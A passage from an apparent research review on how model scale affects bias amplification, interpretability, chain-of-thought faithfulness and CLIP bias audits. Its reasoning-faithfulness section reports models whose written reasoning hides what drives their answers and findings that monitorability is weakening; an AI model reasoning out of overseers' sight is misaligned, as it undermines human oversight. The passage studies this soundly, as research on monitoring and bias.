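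A model's output can also end up in the next model's training data. Suppose half of the next corpus is old text with "she" 80% of the time, and the other half comes from a model that always writes "she". The new corpus has "she" 90% of the time, and a large model trained on it will learn that proportion. If the first model had sampled "she" 80% of the time, the proportion would not have changed.

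Taori and Hashimoto derived a limit on this feedback. In each round, people label *m* new examples, the current model labels *k* more, and developers retrain the model on everything collected so far. If one round of training adds at most *δ* to the bias in the data, the total added over any number of rounds is at most *δ*(*m* + *k*)/*m*. When the model labels 80% of the new examples, this limit is five times *δ*.

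In their experiments, the results depended heavily on *δ*. They used the same picture collection as Zhao and colleagues and selected activities in which about 70% of the people were women. The first model labelled 90% of the people as women, so *δ* was already large, and the figure reached 97% after 16 rounds. In a simpler task, where half of the pictures were of dogs, the share labelled as dogs rose by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds. The method of choosing answers also mattered for text. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks in generated text, a sign of repetition, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with a search for the most likely text.

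More recent work examines whether such loops damage models in general. "Model collapse" is the loss of quality and variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier ones. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether social bias grows before the collapse becomes obvious. They trained a 500-million-parameter model on short biographies, then had it write new ones and trained it on those, for five rounds. A score measuring the gap between how reliably the model recognised men's and women's professions rose from 13.18 to 19.38.

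Over the same rounds, perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, improved from 16.07 to 10.55. Proskurina and colleagues take this as a sign that bias can grow unnoticed. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, so it may have improved only because the generated text became more predictable. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 42% to 32%, which a developer would notice. After the first round, though, accuracy had barely changed, while the bias score had already risen to 15.84. In a variant where the model wrote biographies from a few examples, the bias score peaked at 18.82 and fell back to 13.45 by the fifth round.

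Repeated training can also push a model towards its own biases instead of those of the corpus. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compares the process to a language that each generation of learners simplifies a little. In its experiments with two 7-billion-parameter models, rare forms disappeared before common ones. In the pharmacist example, "he" is the rarer form, so it would tend to disappear, but a model with a strong bias of its own towards "he" could use it more often instead.

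It is unsettled whether training on generated data harms larger models more. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) predicts that it does when the generated data differ considerably from real data, but that this can reverse once a model is large enough to fit its training data exactly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models collapsed when each round's output replaced the earlier data, but that keeping the original data and adding to them avoided collapse across a range of model sizes. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that some mixtures of real and generated text improved models, whereas mixtures with textbook-style generated text increased the loss on other subjects. Generated data can therefore amplify flaws, but developers can largely control this if they know which text came from a model.

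A larger corpus can also have a worse mix of sources. Scaling laws compare models trained on different amounts of the same kind of text, but the supply of good text is limited. Chinchilla was trained on 3.4 passes through Wikipedia and 1.24 passes through its main collection of web pages. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would require 34 passes through Wikipedia, so developers have to look elsewhere for new text.

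Suppose the new text is nine times as large as the old corpus and has "she" for pharmacists 90% of the time. The combined corpus then has "she" 89% of the time, and a model that matches it will be more biased than one that matched the original. Its loss on this sentence will also be lower, at 0.35 instead of 0.50, because one-sided text is easier to predict. If the new text had "she" 60% of the time, the combined figure would be 62% and the bias would almost vanish. The amount of data would be the same in both cases, so an experiment that changes both the amount and the mix cannot show which caused a change in bias.

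### When a better model relies less on group averages

A model that fits the corpus more closely copies its averages, but it also makes more use of clues about individual cases, because using them lowers its loss. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that extra context never increases the average uncertainty about the next token. If an earlier sentence introduces the pharmacist as Mr Khan, the text will nearly always continue with "he". A small model may miss the connection and fall back on the average for pharmacists, while a larger one is more likely to make it.

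A clue has to be strong to make the error in the corpus average unimportant. The corpus average gives odds of 4 to 1 for "she", and the true average gives 1.5 to 1. By Bayes' rule, a clue that is 99 times as common with men as with women lowers the probability of "she" to about 4% with the corpus average and 1.5% with the true one. If the clue is only four times as common with men, the probabilities are 50% and 27%. That gap of 23 percentage points is slightly larger than the original gap of 20, so using weak evidence better does not necessarily reduce the effect of a biased average.

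Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) tested this in a controlled setting in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They divided pictures of objects into two classes and inverted some of the pictures, more often in one class than in the other. Inversion stood in for group identity because it was easy to see and had nothing to do with the object. They then measured how much more strongly inversion was associated with class in the networks' answers than in the data.

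Small networks amplified the bias strongly, which Hall and colleagues attribute to the networks' reliance on the easiest feature. Amplification fell as the networks grew but rose again in the largest ones, even though accuracy was still improving. Their explanation for this rise is that a large network can recognise both the object and the inversion, and uses the inversion to become more confident. Very small training sets produced little amplification, apparently because the networks had not learned the bias. Once the training set passed a certain size, adding more pictures reduced amplification.

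When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the networks had to recognise inversion and the object was the group, the networks were less biased than their data early in training. Amplification seems to occur mainly when the group is easier to recognise than the right answer. Their networks were small image classifiers, so we can't infer from their turning point whether language models have one, or where it would be.

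### Predictions for ambiguous and well-specified questions

These forces lead to different predictions for different kinds of question. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) provides a way to separate them. Each task has a ceiling on reliability, which is the share of the uncertainty about the answer that the input can resolve. Arithmetic has a ceiling of 100%. When the input lacks relevant information, adding that information can raise the ceiling, but adding parameters or training data cannot. Majumdar also counts missing world knowledge as a gap in the input, which is less convincing because a model may have learned the fact in training and stored it in its weights.

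| Type of question | Example | Expected effect of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | The pronoun for a pharmacist about whom nothing else is known | The model's probabilities move towards the proportions in the corpus, from above or below. Choosing the likeliest answer makes the result more one-sided. |
| Well-specified, with evidence in the question | The pronoun for Mr Khan, the pharmacist | The model uses the evidence more and the group average less, so bias shrinks. |
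| Well-specified, but usually answered wrongly in the corpus | A dose that most web pages give incorrectly | The model moves towards the wrong answer, unless reliable sources or later training correct it. |

All three predictions assume that the mix of data stays the same and that instruction tuning does not change the answers. On ambiguous questions, a model that learns to reply "the text does not say" avoids the problem, and the ability to recognise that information is missing may improve with scale. A test that mixes ambiguous and well-specified questions could show no overall trend in social bias even if larger models were more biased on the ambiguous questions and less biased on the rest.

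## Are larger models harder to understand?

Scaling laws predict how large a model's errors will be on average, but not how hard it will be to find out why the model made them. The difficulty can come from three sources:

- The computation may be complicated. A network might combine thousands of weak clues in a way that has no short description.
- The analysis may be expensive. Even a simple mechanism can take a long time to find among billions of weights.
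- The developer may keep the weights or the training data secret.

In the strict sense, a model is opaque if it is hard to understand even with full access to its weights, so secrecy is a separate problem. But a hospital that buys a drug-warning system may face all three problems at once.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data and training computation were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, though the two averages are not strictly comparable because the 2025 edition changed many of the criteria and added new companies. Most companies in both editions still lost points, with Meta down 29 and Mistral down 37. Some also stopped publishing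 facts they had published before. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025.

The index does not compare models by size, so it can't show whether larger models involve more secrecy. AI21's reversal suggests that company policy matters at least as much as size. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download the weights of their main models, yet averaged only 30 points. Researchers can look inside those models but cannot check the text used to train them.

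### Finding a circuit

Most large language models are transformers, a type of network that turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's numbers separately. Every component adds its output to a running total for the token. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token and turns the logits into probabilities.

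A circuit is the smallest set of components and connections that can do a particular task nearly as well as the whole model. A common test sentence is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Researchers can find the circuit for this task as follows:

1. Run the model on the sentence and record how far the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John".
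2. Run it on a second sentence in which Mary gives the drink, and save the output of every component.
3. Run the first sentence again, but replace one component's output with the saved one. If Mary's lead shrinks, the component contributes to the task. A simpler variant switches the component off by setting its output to zero or to its average.
4. Keep the connections with the largest effects, corrupt all the others at once, and look for the smallest set that still performs nearly as well as the whole model.

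*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) required a circuit to keep at least 80% of the model's performance. In a model with 160 million parameters, the circuit for the test sentence amounts to a short algorithm. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use this to direct attention away from "John", and "name-mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end. A similar analysis of the drug network might show whether a high bleeding probability comes from components that respond to enzyme inhibitors or from ones that respond to a long hospital stay.

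Switching off components can also mislead. If other heads take over the work of a missing one, the test understates its importance. And if a component does something that every task needs, such as basic processing of the input, switching it off will ruin the model's performance without revealing how it does the task.

The search takes more computation in larger models. Pythia-160M, the model in the example, has 144 attention heads, and the far larger Chinchilla has 5,120. Testing the heads one at a time takes about 36 times as many runs in Chinchilla, and each run takes more computation. Testing every pair of heads would take about 13 million runs instead of about 10,000. Tigges and colleagues used an approximation that is less accurate than direct testing but scores every connection in the same number of runs, whatever the model's size. Even so, they left the two largest Pythia models, with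 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, out of the search because of the computation required.

### Splitting activations into features

Knowing which components matter is not enough to understand a model if each component has several unrelated functions, as single units often do. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (properties of its input) than it has units.

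Suppose a network has two units but has to represent three drugs. It could use the values (1, 0) for warfarin, (−0.5, 0.87) for aspirin and (−0.5, −0.87) for fluconazole. A value of −0.5 on the first unit could mean aspirin or fluconazole, so the unit has no single meaning, but the two values together identify the drug. This works only when few features are present at a time. For example, a patient on all three drugs would give (0, 0), the same as a patient on none.

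A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition. It learns to rebuild the activations, meaning the values of the first network's units, from a much longer list of features, only a few of which may be active at once:

*â* = *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

Here *â* is the rebuilt list of activations, *b* is a constant, *d*ᵢ is the pattern of activations that stands for feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ is the strength of that feature, which cannot be negative. In the standard version, training minimises

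‖*a* − *â*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

where *a* is the true list of activations. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises the use of many features, with *λ* setting the balance. In the drug example, a successful autoencoder would find three patterns, one for each drug. It would then decompose (−1, 0) into aspirin and fluconazole, although neither drug gives those values by itself. Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, and check the name by raising or lowering the feature and watching how the output changes.

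*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that by mid-2024 researchers had used sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters. So the method works on large models, but its known problems include features that never activate, duplicate features, single concepts split across several features, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from another random start. The last problem particularly weakens the case that the features are the concepts the network actually uses. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) also caution, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, that circuits built from such features may partly reflect the researchers' choice of features. They note that one earlier attempt needed circuits with thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour.

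### What changes as models grow

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people find the units of larger image-recognition networks easier to understand. They had reason to hope so, because a network with more units has less need for superposition.

For each unit, participants saw nine pictures that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then judged which of two new pictures would activate it more. A person who notices that all the strong pictures contain striped fur, for example, can usually answer correctly, while guessing is right 50% of the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks.

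Participants were right about 80% of the time, with little difference between the networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on between 1 million and 400 million pictures, but neither larger size nor more data improved accuracy. Participants did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the test. The 80% figure also overstates how easy all nine networks are to understand, because scores fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues chose new pictures with less extreme effects on the unit.

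The networks therefore remained opaque, and people's understanding of them did not keep up with their capability. Accuracy at classifying pictures ranged from about 60% to 85% across the networks, but people's understanding of the units did not improve to match. There is only weak evidence that the units themselves became harder to understand. The largest network was also tiny by current standards, and if superposition is common, single units were probably the wrong thing to test.

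In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) directly studied a large language model, Chinchilla, to see how it selects the letter of a multiple-choice answer once it has identified the right answer. The 70-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 68% of the time on a standard test. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing, so nobody could have found the circuit that selects the letter by studying the smaller model.

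The usual methods still worked. 45 components, fewer than 1% of Chinchilla's heads and MLPs, accounted for 80% of the direct effects in favour of the right letter. Understanding what these components did was harder. Some heads seemed to pick out a letter by its position in the list, such as third. This explained their behaviour when the options were labelled A to D, but only partly when Lieberum and colleagues replaced the labels with random letters.

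They also set aside the question of how Chinchilla determines which answer is right. That question matters more to a doctor, because a circuit that shows how a model selects "C" is of little use without an explanation of why the model classifies the drugs under "C" as dangerous.

Tigges and colleagues tested the effect of scale more directly by comparing models of different sizes on the same tasks. They used the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text. On the task with John and Mary, models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters used much the same algorithm, with small differences. For instance, the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of head that the others used to detect repeated words.

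The circuits did contain more components in larger models. On four simple tasks, the correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. This is some of the best evidence that opacity grows in degree, although it comes from a handful of models in one family. Tigges and colleagues report the correlation for the number of components, not for their share of the model. A circuit three times as large in a model ten times as large would take longer to read but would make up a smaller fraction of the model.

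Circuits also changed during training. One head in the 160-million-parameter model began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, when other heads took over. A circuit diagram for one version of a model can therefore be inaccurate for the next, even if the algorithm is the same. Larger models tended to keep the same components for longer, which made them easier to study in this respect. But all four tasks were easy enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

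### Does design matter more than size?

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that attention head design predicts a circuit's concentration better than parameter count does. An attention head uses "queries" and "keys" to select earlier tokens, and "values" to carry information from them. In the standard design, each head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. According to Venkatesh, most leading models in use have this design or a similar one.

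The experiment compared three Pythia models, which use the standard design, with three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which use the grouped design. Venkatesh switched off heads in order of importance until performance on a task had fallen by 80%. The tasks were the John and Mary task, repeating a pattern of random tokens, and completing facts such as the capital of France. The table shows how many heads had to be switched off. The results for facts include only those that all three models in a family could complete correctly.

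| Model | Attention design | Names | Repeated pattern | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Standard | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Standard | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Standard | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Grouped | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Pythia-160M could not do the pattern task at all, so it had no circuit to break. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on the facts task, the paper's table gives one attention head, but its text gives eight.

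Neither family shows a steady increase with size on all three tasks. For Pythia, changing which facts are tested reverses the trend. When Venkatesh tested each model on all the facts it knew, the counts fell from 135 to 36 to 4 as model size increased, so the largest model had the most concentrated circuit. These results are evidence against the idea that circuits always spread out as models grow.

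They are weaker evidence that attention design is the cause, because the two families also differ in their training data, training methods and how they divide text into tokens. Venkatesh acknowledges this and says that only matched models, trained with and without grouped attention, could isolate the effect. The factual questions also had a different format in each family.

The counts may not measure the same thing, either. Switching off one shared set of keys and values in a Qwen2.5 model disrupts all six or seven query heads that use it. If we count those query heads individually, the largest Qwen2.5 model would need 42 for the pattern task, against 28 for the largest Pythia, and seven for names, against three. The Qwen2.5 circuits would still be clearly more concentrated only on facts.

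Another problem is that the damage was to the first layer, which every later layer depends on. Disabling attention in this layer (layer 0) reduced accuracy on facts by 97.2% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 92.8% in Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 36.4% in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Venkatesh concludes that above a certain size, the circuit for facts collapses into a single bottleneck in the first layer. But the model may have stopped working altogether, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the first layer contains the facts.

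Venkatesh did run a control on the names task, in which switching off a random head in a middle layer did no damage. This shows that the first-layer head is unusually important, but not that it is specific to the task. With its most important head switched off, Qwen2.5-1.5B also ranked the wrong name above the right one, rather than scoring them about equally. This is only weak evidence of task-specific damage, because the wrong name occurs twice in the sentence and a broken model might well repeat the most frequent name.

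A better control would test whether the model can still predict ordinary text without the head. Another would keep the supposed circuit and corrupt everything else, as Tigges and colleagues did. The main results include neither control. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, layer 0 was critical for both names and facts, which makes it more likely that removing heads there damaged the models generally. The names result for Qwen2.5-0.5B is more convincing because its critical head was in the last layer, so no later layer depended on it.

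Even if researchers found a genuine one-head circuit, they would know only where to look. They would still have to work out what the head computes, which Lieberum and colleagues found difficult. Barez and colleagues call the distance between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it the "interpretability gap", and warn that it may widen as models scale. The gap could widen even if every existing circuit became easier to find, because capabilities could grow faster than understanding. They list incomplete explanations, scalability and failure to generalise among the open problems, and consider it unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious safety failures. They also warn that a partial explanation can produce false confidence.

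Analyzing models could still become less work, because researchers increasingly use AI models to do it. A better model may be harder to analyze but also better at analyzing. People would then need to know whether they can trust the explanation from the model doing the analysis. Trust is already a problem when models explain their own behavior.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. If a model writes "fluconazole slows the breakdown of warfarin, so reduce the dose", a doctor can check the pharmacology without looking at the model's weights. But the text explains the answer only if it is faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its conclusion, and even correct reasoning can be unfaithful.

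*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four common tests:

- Early answering: ask for the answer without the reasoning. If the answer is the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning.
- Added mistakes: insert an error into the reasoning. If the answer depends on the reasoning, it should often change.
- Paraphrasing: reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. The answer should stay the same.
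- Filler: replace the reasoning with meaningless tokens. If the answer survives, the content of the reasoning was not necessary.

Another method is to plant a clue in the question, such as a remark that suggests a wrong answer, and see whether a model that follows the clue mentions it. In early experiments, such clues could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning.

Researchers disagree about the effect of size. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites one finding that faithfulness rises with size up to about 13 billion parameters and then falls, and another that larger models are generally more faithful. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) also concludes that larger models follow their written steps more.

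*Lie to Me* (2026) found almost no relationship between model size and faithfulness. Across 12 reasoning models, the number of parameters active for each token explained only about 7% of the variation in faithfulness. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%, while one with only 5.1 billion active parameters scored 84.9%. Something else must matter more, and *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) suggests that it is reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which predicted faithfulness better than size did in its sample. For instance, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 was more faithful than DeepSeek's 685-billion-parameter V3.2. But models from xAI and Google did not fit the pattern, so training can't be the full explanation either.

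Part of the disagreement probably comes from the difficulty of the questions. When asked whether aspirin and warfarin are a risky combination, a large model may give the same answer with or without written reasoning, while a small model may have to work through the steps. An early-answering test would then rate the small model as more faithful, although both wrote the same correct explanation. On a harder question, such as the right dose for a patient on nine drugs, the large model might need the steps as well.

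*Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its activations while it is still writing. The probes' early predictions were more accurate in larger models, probably because those models had more knowledge stored in their weights. In smaller models, the written reasoning lagged less behind what the probes could predict. More capable models may therefore write more text that only appears to work out an answer they already have.

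As models improve, their written reasoning is likely to become less reliable as an explanation unless developers train specifically for faithfulness. Two recent studies of leading models support this prediction. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better initial training can do more reasoning without writing it down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening.

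### Training networks to be simpler

Developers can also try to make the network itself readable instead of explaining it afterwards. Concept bottleneck models predict named concepts before giving an answer. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead let the network learn its own concepts but limited the number of connections it could use.

In an ordinary "dense" network, nearly every weight is nonzero. Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. A unit with few connections can't easily take part in many jobs, so each job should end up with its own small circuit.

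They tested this on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a quotation should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many components as they could while keeping the error below a fixed limit. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense models with a similar loss.

The complete circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit detects that a quotation mark has occurred, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. An attention head then uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end. The circuit is sufficient, because the model can still do the task when Gao and colleagues fix every other component at its average value, and necessary, because the model does badly when they disable only the circuit.

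In a second circuit, the model computes how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. This level of detail let Gao and colleagues predict that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An explanation that predicts a new kind of mistake is much stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible label on a component. With a comparable explanation of the drug network, a hospital could predict which patients the network will get wrong before any of them come to harm.

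A larger network can be easier to understand than a smaller one if training forces it to leave most of its connections unused. When Gao and colleagues kept the model's size fixed and set more of its weights to zero, its circuits became simpler but the model became less capable. When they increased the total number of parameters but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the model became both more capable and easier to understand.

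Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because current hardware and software handle scattered weights inefficiently. If the cost rose in proportion, training a sparse equivalent of Gemini Ultra would cost $19 billion to $191 billion instead of $191 million. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. They also had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

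They propose two ways around this. One is to build a series of readable models, up to about GPT-3's ability, in the hope that larger dense models contain similar circuits. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's unit that represents the type of quotation mark and translated the change across the bridge. The dense model then became much more likely to produce the other type of mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect.

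*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights. It found that researchers could explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models one at a time, far more than in a dense model. Zero weights need no explanation, so most of such a network is interpretable in this sense. But the models were small, and Gao and colleagues found that even sparse circuits become less tidy on harder tasks, with concepts spread over several units that also have other functions. They concede that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case removing connections could reduce the work of analysis without making the computation understandable.

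## Do bigger image datasets make models more biased?

The best-known direct test of whether more training data worsens social bias comes from image models. LAION, a German non-profit, published two datasets of captioned web images. LAION-400M has about 400 million captioned images, and LAION-2B-en has about 2.3 billion. The open-source project OpenCLIP offers the same model designs trained on each dataset, so researchers could compare models that differed mainly in training data.

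### How an image-text model labels a photograph

OpenCLIP's models use the same method as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Training moves the two lists closer together when the picture and sentence belong to the same pair, and further apart when they don't.

To label a picture, a user writes a sentence for each possible label, such as "A photo of a criminal". The model computes the similarity *c* between the picture and each sentence, which is the cosine of the angle between their lists. A formula then converts the similarities into probabilities:

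*p*ₖ = exp(100 *c*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(100 *c*ⱼ)

Here *p*ₖ is the probability of label *k*, and the sum runs over all the candidate labels. Multiplying by 100 turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. With two labels and similarities of 0.26 and 0.25, the first label gets a probability of 73%. With 0.28 and 0.25, it gets 95%. The probabilities always add up to 100%, so some label gets the highest probability even if none fits.

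The Chicago Face Dataset contains standardised portraits of 597 people, all wearing the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression. They reported their own race and gender by choosing from a short list. Nothing in the pictures shows whether a person has committed a crime, so a model that labels one group "criminal" more often is responding to how people in that group look.

### The 2023 audit

In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) first ran 3.2 million captions from the smaller collection and 12.8 million from the larger one through a program that detects hateful, targeted and aggressive language. The program flagged 0.298% of the captions from the smaller collection and 0.344% of those from the larger one, an increase of about 15%. The paper's headline figure of nearly 12% is more cautious because it compares the lowest plausible value for the larger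 collection with the highest plausible value for the smaller one.

The samples are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the program makes mistakes. For example, a joke about a man who ought to burn his trousers scored 0.517 for aggression, just above the threshold of 0.5.

Birhane and colleagues then tested OpenCLIP's ViT-L-14, which has 428 million parameters, on the Chicago faces. They gave it eight labels to choose from: "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". All but "human being" came from OpenAI's own bias test of CLIP. The animal labels test for a failure seen in 2015, when Google's photo app labelled two Black friends as gorillas.

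With the larger dataset, the share of Black men whose top label was "criminal" rose from 14% to 77%, and the share of Black women from 21% to 41%. Across all 597 people, the share labelled "human being" fell from 19% to 9%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, rose from 73.9% to 75.4%, so a developer who checked only that score would have seen a small improvement.

### The 2024 audit

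A second audit, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), found that the effect depended on the model. It ran the same test on 14 models, which were saved versions of five designs. Only three of the designs had versions for both datasets. In the designs' names, B and L stand for "base" and "large", and the number is the width in pixels of the square patches the model cuts a picture into. The table shows how often each design's top label was "criminal" after training on 400 million pairs and on 2 billion.

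| Design | Parameters | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 151 million | 99% → 80% | 98% → 51% | 89% → 33% | 89% → 10% |
| ViT-B-16 | 150 million | 89% → 49% | 84% → 38% | 63% → 27% | 42% → 10% |
| ViT-L-14 | 428 million | 12% → 77% | 2% → 71% | 8% → 61% | 0% → 29% |

The paper's summary gives increases of 65% and 69% for Black and Latino men in the larger model, and decreases of 20% and 47% in the smaller ones. These figures are percentage-point changes, and the decreases are from ViT-B-32.

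In this table, the same increase in data had opposite effects on different model designs, so more data does not always make models more biased. The highest rate for Black men came from a smaller model trained on the smaller dataset. Larger models may still pick up more stereotypes from larger datasets, but the evidence for this comes from only one large design.

How often a model labels people criminals also doesn't measure its social bias. With more data, the gap between Black and White men in ViT-L-14 grew from 4 to 16 percentage points, but the ratio between their rates fell from 1.5 to 1.3. In ViT-B-32, the label became rarer for everyone, while the gap grew from 10 to 46 points and the ratio from 1.1 to 2.4, partly because the model had at first labeled nearly every man a criminal, which left little room for a gap. Still, ViT-B-32 appears to improve with more data, yet it had the largest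 increase in racial disparity.

In two cases, the extra data mostly shifted a model from one offensive label to another. For Black men in ViT-L-14, "criminal" rose by 63 percentage points and "suspicious person" fell by 65. The reverse happened for Black women in ViT-B-32, where "criminal" fell by 69 points and "suspicious person" rose by 62. When all the offensive labels are counted together, White women fared worst from the extra data in ViT-L-14, as their share of "human being" labels fell by 56 points.

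The paper also reports that animal labels became less likely with more data, but the models almost never chose those labels in the first place. The decreases were one or two percentage points and occurred only in ViT-B-32.

### What else changed between the two datasets

LAION kept a picture only if an earlier CLIP model scored it as similar enough to its caption, with a threshold of 0.30 for the smaller collection and 0.28 for the larger one. Birhane and colleagues also suspect that the larger collection drew more heavily on low-quality parts of the web. Either difference could have made the data worse, regardless of the collection's size. The models trained on the larger collection also trained for longer, on 32 to 34 billion examples, compared with about 13 billion (32 passes through 400 million pairs) for the models trained on the smaller one.

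The choice of labels matters too. Seven of the eight labels were offensive, and people seldom caption a portrait "a photo of a human being". Birhane and colleagues concede that a synonym for "human being", or a different set of labels, could easily reverse the results, but they argue that they made the most standard choices at every step and still found serious harm. Their finding is a good reason not to trust these models with photographs of people, but it doesn't show that the size of the dataset caused the harm.

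In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) tested ViT-B-32 and ViT-L-14 on about 11,000 portraits from the FairFace collection and 4,934 pictures of people in everyday scenes from the PATA collection. Crime labels were much rarer than in the Chicago test. ViT-L-14 applied them to 3% of the FairFace portraits after training on either LAION dataset. On the PATA pictures, the rate was 8% after training on the smaller dataset and 7% after training on the larger one. The jump to 77% in the Chicago test therefore depends heavily on the pictures and labels.

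The racial disparity was more robust. Al Sahili and colleagues measured it as the relative difference between two groups' rates, averaged over all pairs. If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminal, the score is 0.5. For crime labels in ViT-L-14, the larger dataset raised the score from 2.76 to 4.02 on FairFace and from 2.18 to 4.64 on PATA. In ViT-B-32, the score fell on one benchmark and rose on the other.

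Their table shows that with more LAION data, bias scores rose in 14 of 24 comparisons and fell in 10, yet they conclude that every measure of bias got worse. The comparisons cover crime labels and two kinds of personality stereotype, for both race and gender. Model size had a more consistent effect on racial disparity in crime labels, which was higher in the larger model in all four comparisons on LAION data. Among OpenAI's models, trained on a private dataset, the larger model had a higher disparity on FairFace but a lower one on PATA.

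### From captions to models

If the captions are responsible, they should contain the stereotypes. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic tools to locate about 200 million people in the smaller collection and estimate their gender and race from their appearance. They then searched for captions containing any of 63 words related to crime. Men appeared with these words 57% more often than their share of all the pictures would predict, Black people 51% more often and Middle Eastern people 206% more often. White and East Asian people appeared 22% less often. The Chicago Face Dataset has no Middle Eastern category, so the two audits could not test for the strongest of these associations.

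Girrbach and colleagues also measured how gender bias passes from data to models. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated the share of women among the pictures whose captions used the word. They compared this share with how strongly a CLIP model associated the word with pictures of women. A linear relationship between the two explained 57% to 71% of the variation across words, depending on the test pictures. For two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, it explained about 64%.

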